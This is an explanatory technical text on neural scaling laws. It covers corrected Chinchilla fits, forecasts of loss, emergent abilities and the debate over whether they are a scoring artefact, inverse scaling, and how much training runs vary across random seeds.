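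Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these values were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and the formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. The fitted value of b was 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 makes the third term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla researchers confirmed. The corrected formula is

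L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, published values | Loss, corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 35 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.959 | 1.996 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.930 | 1.979 |
| 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.002 | 2.009 |

The two versions' predictions differ by less than 3% in every row, but they imply different ways to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. The first and third rows take the same number of operations. With the published values, the smaller of these two models has the lower predicted loss, and the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected values give the larger model the lower loss and a best ratio of about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

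Parameter count predicts loss only together with the amount of training data. The last row has GPT-3's size and amount of training text. GPT-3 has two and a half times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but the formula gives it a higher loss because it was trained on much less text.

The exact way of counting parameters matters less. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published counts for the Chinchilla models differ by up to 15.2% from a standard calculation based on the models' dimensions. They refitted the formula with three sets of counts, and neither its constants nor the ratio of 20 changed meaningfully. If every count is too high by the same percentage, a larger A compensates. Adding the same number to every count distorts the fit more, because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage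 and so bends the curve. This can happen when one study includes embeddings and another leaves them out.

### Forecasts made in advance

A formula that fits past training runs may fail on new ones, so a better test is to forecast a run's loss before it finishes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early, well-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. It reported that the forecast was highly accurate. But it showed the match only in a graph, without an error figure, and kept GPT-4's parameter count and training compute secret, so outsiders can't check the forecast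 or tell what it shows about size in particular.

Later reports state how accurate the forecasts were. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a forecast for the largest model in Delphi, a family of openly available research models. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The developers recorded the forecast in advance, using 1/300 of the compute of the full run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of it. *Predict before you train* (2026) tested the method on models of particle physics data. It forecast the losses of five models that used up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit. The forecasts were wrong by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

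Such percentages make forecasts look slightly better than they are, because most of the loss is the constant E. For Chinchilla, 1% of the loss is 0.02, which is about how much the loss would rise if the model had half as many parameters. An error of 1% is therefore too large to distinguish a model from one half its size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the usual formula to Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and found an average error of 1.34% on larger ones. A more flexible curve reduced this to 0.79%. The Delphi and particle physics forecasts were accurate enough to detect a halving of the parameter count.

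Researchers who compared many scaling laws were less optimistic, according to MIT News. They concluded that differences between random seeds make an error of about 4% the best one can expect, but that predictions with errors of up to 20% can still be useful. Since the Delphi and particle physics forecasts did much better, 4% is probably not a limit for a family of models trained with one consistent method for forecasting loss.

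### Loss curves that coincide across sizes

The whole loss curve is predictable, as well as the final loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the loss curves of transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, each trained for the length of time that made the best use of its compute. They subtracted the estimated irreducible loss, E, from each curve, divided the rest by its final value, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different sizes coincided.

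The scaling law explains this. At the best training length, the term for limited parameters and the term for limited text stay in a fixed ratio as models grow, so dividing by the final value cancels the effect of size. For example, if both exponents were ½, the two terms would be equal at the end of training. A quarter of the way through, the text term would be twice its final value and the parameter term would be unchanged, so their sum would be 1.5 times its final value in a network of any size.

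When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the loss curves for different model sizes differed less late in training than those from repeated runs of one model with different seeds. Part of this closeness comes from dividing each curve by its own final value, which forces them all to meet at the end. The result is evidence about the shape of the curves, and predicting the final loss still requires a scaling law.

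Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. It appeared only when models of all sizes had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and an optimiser that averaged its updates over the same share of the run. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide because the developers didn't keep these constant. Bergsma and colleagues also used the shared curve to detect faults. In a run with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical error made the loss drift away from the curve well before the loss visibly rose. *Abra* (2026) reports coinciding curves in six image-generating models, so the pattern isn't specific to language.

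### The infinite-width limit

Loss is an average over tokens, but that alone doesn't explain why networks of different sizes learn so similarly. Part of the explanation is that a wide layer also works like an average, because the next layer combines the contributions of all its neurons. If n neurons contribute independently, the random variation shrinks as 1/√n, so going from 128 neurons to GPT-3's width of 12,288 reduces it almost tenfold.

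The mathematics is simplest in the limit of infinite width. Take a network with output f(x) and a single training example, x₁, whose right answer is y₁. If the loss is half the squared error, one small training step changes the output for any input x by about

−η × K(x, x₁) × (f(x₁) − y₁)

where η is the learning rate. K(x, x₁) measures how much a correction to the answer for x₁ also moves the answer for x. To calculate it, one takes each weight's effect on f(x), multiplies it by the same weight's effect on f(x₁), and adds up the products for all the weights. K is called the neural tangent kernel.

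In an ordinary network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled weights, the randomness in K averages out, and each weight moves so little that K stays the same during training. Training then follows a fixed equation, which one can solve without training the network. Suppose K(x₁, x₁) = 2, K(x, x₁) = 1 and η = 0.1. Every step reduces the error on x₁ by 20%, so about 11% is left after 10 steps, and the output for x moves half as far as the output for x₁. If both outputs start at 0 and the right answer for x₁ is 1, they approach 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x. The starting outputs can still vary with the seed.

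This limit leaves out much of what makes neural networks useful. Because K never changes, the network can't develop features suited to its task, such as neurons that respond to edges in a photograph. The limit also keeps the length of training fixed as the width grows, but developers train larger models for longer, so small deviations have more time to build up. A network that had reached its limit would gain nothing from extra width, but the Chinchilla formula gives a lower loss for every increase in N, so real language models haven't reached this limit.

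### Agreement between realistic widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how far the regularity extends to practical networks. They scaled the starting weights and learning rates so that networks could learn features even at infinite width. They then trained networks of many widths and looked for the width beyond which the loss curves stopped changing.

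| Task | Passes through the data | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, about 5 million small generated images | 1 | about 128 |
| ImageNet photographs | 4 | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | 1 | about 4,000 |

All of these widths are within the range that developers use. Besides having similar average loss, the wide networks gave the right answer nearly the same score on a particular test image or missing word, and their internal representations were similar. In these experiments, adding parameters made a network's individual predictions depend less on its exact width and random starting weights.

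On ImageNet and on text, narrower networks gradually fell behind as training went on, while the losses of wider ones stayed close to each other for longer. Vyas and colleagues attributed this partly to random variation from the starting weights, which shrank in proportion to 1/width and which they could remove by averaging the outputs of many networks. Narrow networks also had a disadvantage that averaging couldn't remove, since a single wide network still did better than a group of narrow ones. When the networks trained on the same images many times, their losses on those images differed even at the largest widths, although their performance on new images converged. The evidence that networks of different widths behave alike is therefore strongest early in training and on data the network sees only once or a few times.

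### Badly tuned small runs

Forecasts of a large model's loss depend on runs of small models, which are harder to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that this difficulty explains why many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. They tried many hyperparameter settings, such as learning rates, and fitted scaling laws to the best run at each size from 4 million to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not see a reliable law. With 64, a rough one appeared, and with 256, it was accurate enough to predict the losses of models several times larger.

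Larger models were much less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings will miss that range about 72% of the time with the smaller model, but only about 27% with the larger one. These misses add random errors to the losses that the forecaster extrapolates from. But 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters take only about as much compute as one run with a billion, if the amount of text grows in proportion to model size.

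Forecasts are less accurate when a law is fitted to too few small runs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of only two sizes, 14 million and 30 million parameters, and used it to predict the loss of models with 60 million to 600 million. The typical error was about 8%, several times that of the best forecasts.

### Changed data

A scaling law applies to one kind of training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used C4, a public collection of web pages, and had to fit new constants because the published Chinchilla values came from a different collection. A developer who changes the mixture of text between the small runs and the large one can't assume the curve fitted to the small runs will still predict the large run's loss.

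Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on the same data had similar abilities if they reached the same loss, whatever their design. When models are trained on different data, a lower loss doesn't reliably indicate a more capable model. They therefore recommend small experiments for comparing designs but don't yet consider them dependable for choosing data.

### Extrapolating too far

Even with good tuning and unchanged data, forecast errors grow as the forecast extends to larger scales. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the gap in scale. An error of 0.01 in the exponent of a compute law changes the forecast for the reducible part of the loss (the part above E) by about 5% at 100 times the compute and 10% at 10,000 times.

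The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that general-purpose regression methods fit the Chinchilla data better than the Chinchilla formula does, although both imply a similar division of compute between parameters and text. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the formula worked well up to about 20 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, but its accuracy deteriorated quickly from about 100 times.

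Their alternative treats training as a noisy descent into a bowl with infinitely many directions, each of which matters less than the one before. A model with N parameters can move along only the first N. If the n-th direction contributes an amount proportional to 1/n^1.34, the directions left out add up to roughly a constant divided by N^0.34, which is the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula. The alternative also accounts for noise, which depends on how many examples go into each update. The Chinchilla formula fitted the small runs more closely, but its error was 3.6 times as large as the alternative's on models with up to 2 billion parameters and about 1,000 times the compute of those runs. So part of the difficulty of predicting loss far beyond the fitted runs comes from the formula.

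Even a better formula requires an estimate of E, which is hard to get from small runs because their losses are still far above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the estimates of E varied widely. This uncertainty affected their comparison of two transformer designs, which differ in whether a step that keeps signals at a steady scale comes before or after each part of a layer. The "before" design had the lower loss at the sizes they tested. With a separate E for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, and the "after" design had the lower predicted loss at larger sizes. With a shared E, the "before" design kept the lower predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues preferred the "before" design because it was easier to tune and did better at sizes close to those they had measured.

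## Abilities that appear abruptly as models grow

A forecaster who knows what loss a model will reach still doesn't know which tasks it will be able to do. The main evidence that increasing a model's size has unexpected effects is that some abilities seemed to be missing in smaller models and then appeared suddenly in larger ones.

### Jumps reported in 2022

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that large models have predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. One of their examples is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time, while the model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Another is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. DeepMind's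 Gopher models scored below 30%, barely better than guessing, at every size under 6 billion parameters, but 60% at 280 billion.

A language model's performance on a single task is harder to predict than its average loss, just as one day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what the model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that goes from guessing these digits to always getting them right lowers its loss on them from 2.3 to 0, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0000023. Even the best loss forecasts have errors about a thousand times larger than that.

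The usual definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ones, and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including these:

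| Test | Model family | Parameters when performance rose above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (26 subjects) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (30 subjects) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
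| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Even in these results, the parameter count at which an ability appeared varied between models. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 for the same arithmetic, while Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same compute. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability first appears isn't fixed, and that better training data could lower it. The developers had also trained only a few sizes. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see how performance changed in that range.

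Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a forecast can go wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that its one-directional design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a one-directional design but far more parameters and compute.

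Some methods of using a model also worked only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. But a related method, training models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition, already helped at 40 million parameters.

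### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is right, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, then

whole-answer accuracy = p^L

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 10 tokens, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

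| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest in the first column but produces little change in the last. The much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the whole-answer score by 55 percentage points. A short test exaggerates the contrast. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test and so appearing to have no ability.

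The same formula makes GPT-3's improvement at three-digit addition look much less abrupt. If each sum had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The rise from 43% to 93% is still large, but the last model also had about 13 times as many parameters as the one before it.

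Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As model size increased, performance on the longer answers jumped when the researchers scored only whole answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although the researchers acknowledge that a model's errors aren't independent.

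Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way, because they usually give full credit if the model's most probable option is right and none otherwise. Suppose four models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.46, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.55 to the right answer to a two-option question. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this more generally as comparing a smooth score with a threshold. The average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size; otherwise, it rises gradually.

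The two scoring rules, whole-answer matching and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in the BIG-Bench collection of tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers on some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model assigned to the options, the jumps disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, around 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations, and a few of these could show a jump by chance.

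"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the choice of measure can create apparent jumps where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks were trained to reproduce photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the measure counted only the photographs that a network reproduced to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to arrive suddenly.

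### When only the whole answer matters

A user may need the whole answer to be right, since a bank account number with one wrong digit is useless and a program with one wrong token may not run. For such a user, the rise from 0.35 to 0.90 in the table is a real change in what the model is good for. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring rule depends on what people want. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under one scoring rule and gradually under a finer one.

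Whether the jump is predictable matters more to a forecaster than whether it is steep. If accuracy per token follows a smooth trend, a forecaster can extrapolate it and use the formula to predict when whole answers will start to be correct. However, the conversion magnifies errors. For a 10-token answer, a forecast of 0.95 per token gives a whole-answer accuracy of 0.60, while 0.97 gives 0.74.

Wei and colleagues had already found limits to this approach. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near zero or chance. But this did not let the researchers predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Smooth progress on a finer measure shows that small models are learning something, but a forecaster also needs to know how much they must learn to do the task.

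### Jumps that remain under finer scores

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergent abilities in language models were artefacts, not that such abilities are impossible. At the time, they couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they couldn't rescore those models' answers. According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers found sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations during training. It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the network's internal mechanism.

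A task can also have a minimum requirement that applies however it is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterexample to the idea that emergence is a mirage. But the requirement is for depth, so adding parameters by widening the layers wouldn't meet it. A forecaster who can work out the minimum depth from the task can also predict the jump, however sudden. For most practical tasks, though, nobody knows the minimum depth.

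In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) argues that disputes over scoring are irrelevant to whether an ability is emergent. He considers an ability such as recognising cats emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the simple arithmetic of its neurons. This may justify the word, but it doesn't show that abilities are unpredictable. Loss is also a property of the whole network that nobody derives from individual neurons, yet researchers forecast it well from smaller networks.

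### Abilities and pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether loss predicts abilities better than size does. They trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks at repeated points during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same basic design and were trained on the same mixture of text.

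Models of different sizes fell on the same curve in plots of task performance against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well if their losses were equal. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, mostly showed the same pattern, except early in the largest model's training.

On eight of the tasks, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. These were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tasks are harder. A reading test with nearly the same format as MMLU showed no threshold, but its questions were about a supplied passage, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

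The threshold remained under finer scores. The probability that a model gave to the right MMLU answer also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve before then, but this doesn't mean that the models were learning the subjects. A question's Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

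Suppose a model always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each. If each option is right equally often, the model's accuracy is at chance and its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns to give all four options a probability of 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although its accuracy is still at chance. The models' Brier scores got no better than 0.75 until the models passed the threshold. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weaker evidence of gradual learning than it seems, and this may also apply to some of LaMDA's results.

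A threshold in loss also explains why a jump can appear at different parameter counts. Suppose an ability requires a loss of 2.1 and the corrected Chinchilla formula from the previous section holds. A model then needs about 12 billion parameters to reach that loss with 300 billion training tokens, but only about 5 billion with 1.4 trillion tokens. Researchers who trained every model on the same amount of text would see the ability appear at a particular size, but that size would be smaller if they used more text. Consistent with this, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters.

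Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower loss. This definition doesn't depend on parameter count, but it still leaves emergent abilities partly unpredictable. Someone who had only seen models with losses above 2.2 could not have told from their MMLU scores that improvement was about to begin. The results also don't show whether there are further thresholds at lower losses. Near any threshold, repeated runs with different seeds may also differ in whether they have the ability.

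### How far the link with loss holds

Du and colleagues kept the model design and tokenizer fixed. A 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, cited in Lourie and colleagues (2026), reported that the link also holds when these change, as long as the training data stay the same.

Differences in training data can break the link between a model's loss and its performance on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so every model's loss must be measured on a common text. When that text was C4, models with the same loss did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, whichever collection they were trained on. When it was a collection of computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same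 loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the common text reversed which training collection looked better. Two models can have the same average loss even though one predicts code better and the other predicts stories better.

### Forecasting test scores

The simplest forecasts assume that performance on a task is a straight-line function of some simple transformation of the loss, for example

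score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. Lourie and colleagues checked this kind of law on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, fitted it closely. On the other 28, performance was too noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse as models improved, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

The figure of 39% applies only to these experiments, so the other 61% of abilities aren't necessarily unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues compared 10 of the tasks with results from a second study and found that the trends could depend on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean scaling law in the second, which used a different number of answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but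 only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The researchers think better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

Sharp rises are especially hard to forecast from one side. Forecasters often use a logistic law, an S-shaped curve that starts at chance and levels off at a ceiling. Imagine two tasks with four answer options and a ceiling of 90%. Accuracy on each is

0.25 + 0.65 / (1 + e^(20 × (loss − m)))

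where m is the loss at which the model is halfway between chance and the ceiling. It is 2.1 for one task and 2.0 for the other.

| Loss | Accuracy if m = 2.1 | Accuracy if m = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2.3 | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| 2.05 | 72.5% | 42.5% |

Accuracies on the tasks differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point at a loss of 2.5 and by 30 points at a loss of 2.05. No test of ordinary length would reveal the smaller difference, so a forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.5 can't tell the tasks apart. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, they couldn't predict the larger difference.

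A more flexible method sometimes forecasts better than logistic laws. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 19.5 million parameters to forecast the test scores of language models, using 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. To forecast a new run, the network uses the scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens, which retain details that an average loss hides. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws. The logistic laws had the advantage of using the model's true later losses, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

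The method also gave useful forecasts for runs unlike those it had learned from, including runs of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It picked the better of two competing models in 76.6% of cases, about 13 percentage points more than logistic laws did.

The forecaster needs data from the beginning of the run it forecasts, so a developer can't use it to predict what a larger model will do before training starts, which was the problem raised by the jumps of 2022. The errors are also small partly because some scores change little in models of this size. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the earlier runs would have been wrong by only 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic law and 2.0 for the new method.

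These forecasts also cover only tests somebody has thought to write. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give a language model any text as input, so some of its abilities may remain unknown until someone happens to try the right input. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues add that larger models tend to be harder to characterise. This is a better argument for a link between size and surprise than the jumps on known tests, because testers can miss more abilities in a model that has more of them. But the argument depends on the range of a model's abilities, to which parameter count is only a rough guide.

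### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Performance on some tasks falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) presented 11 such tasks, collected through a public contest. In a 2023 follow-up, Jason Wei and other Google researchers tested these tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. As models grew, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six (called U-shaped scaling), and rose on one. Extrapolating the original downward trends would therefore have given wrong predictions for most of the tasks.

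U-shaped scaling can occur even if every underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a test takes ordinary questions with two options and inserts the word "not", so that the right answer is reversed. A model needs to know the answer to the ordinary question and also to notice the "not". If it knows the answer with probability q and notices the "not" with probability n, independently, then

accuracy = n × q + (1 − n) × (1 − q)

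where guessing counts as q = 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions (q) | Chance of noticing "not" (n) | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Very large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% |

The medium model scores lower than the small one because it usually applies its greater knowledge to the wrong question. A forecaster who saw only these two models' final scores would expect further decline. Measuring the two skills separately would show that both were improving, which would give the forecaster a better chance of predicting the recovery.

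In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported a similar reversal for fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. This training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different design, so the size at which the effect changed direction wasn't fixed either.

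## How much two training runs of the same size differ

Most of the graphs used to support claims of sudden abilities show one training run at each size. If a different random seed could have changed the result, the size at which an ability first appears depends partly on chance, and parameter count determines only how likely the ability is to appear. Researchers can test this by training the same design on the same data many times, changing only the seed.

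### Loss and ordinary test scores

The random seed has little effect on pretraining loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports three groups of five training runs of a model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss (roughly, a typical run's distance from the average) was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of randomness contributed independently, the last figure would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), about 0.0105. Either one apparently sends training down a different path, and adding the other changes little, though five runs per group give only rough estimates.

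Runs of a larger model varied even less. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the standard deviation of the loss for a model with 1.5 billion parameters was between 0.0002 and 0.0032, although each of the three runs also used a different sample of text. By comparison, halving Chinchilla's parameter count would raise its predicted loss by about 0.02.

Test scores vary more, especially on short tests. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The scores below are from the end of training, and the standard deviations are averages over 21 points during training.

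| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.41 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 points |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points |

Each HumanEval problem counts for 0.61 points, so the typical difference on that test is less than two problems. The models were already improving steadily on these tests. On the standard version of MMLU, all ten still scored close to chance, so the study can't show whether the seed affects when that score jumps. The score of a single 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture of text did jump, but only after about 800 billion tokens.

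Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that random starting weights and data order can cause accuracy to swing by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. This is closer to the results of Madaan and colleagues than it looks, because the gap between the best and worst of ten runs is usually about three standard deviations. But it is large enough to mislead a researcher who compares two designs with one run each. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on downstream tasks. On a grammar test, however, the apparent effect of the training method under study ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds.

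Occasionally a training run fails. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size, except in two runs at the largest size, whose training loss suddenly spiked and which ended with unusual scores. If all fifty runs had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have been at the largest size about 4% of the time. This suggests that larger models are less stable under this training recipe, but two runs are too few to establish it. Statistics of the weights showed the two failed runs departing from the others long before their scores fell, but predicting a run's final performance from such statistics took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

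### Abilities that only some seeds learn

A small standard deviation is a poor description of training runs if some learn a skill and others don't, because the results don't cluster around one average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for such splits by training small transformers with hundreds of seeds at every size. They trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds per size. They also trained models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size.

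At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer problems and one that failed. As the addition models grew, the most common result jumped at a certain width or depth, when successful runs began to outnumber failed ones. The share of runs that succeeded, meaning they reached at least 20% accuracy, mostly rose gradually through the same sizes, as did the average accuracy of the successful runs.

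Graphs with one run per size can therefore look very different. With one seed, accuracy on the counting task stayed low and then jumped as size increased, while with another it rose almost in a straight line. Using the same seed at every size doesn't link the runs, because networks of different sizes start with unrelated weights. Each curve is in effect a series of separate random draws, and it jumps when a run from the failing group is followed by one from the successful group at the next size.

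All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many apparent jumps, doesn't explain the split. Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by taking the highest token loss in each answer and averaging over answers. This score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but the runs still formed two groups.

Learning a skill also requires a minimum size. Successful addition runs suddenly appeared once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most seeds succeeded. Single-layer counting models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on longer sequences, however wide they were. Between the minimum size and the size at which nearly every run succeeds, the outcome depends on the seed.

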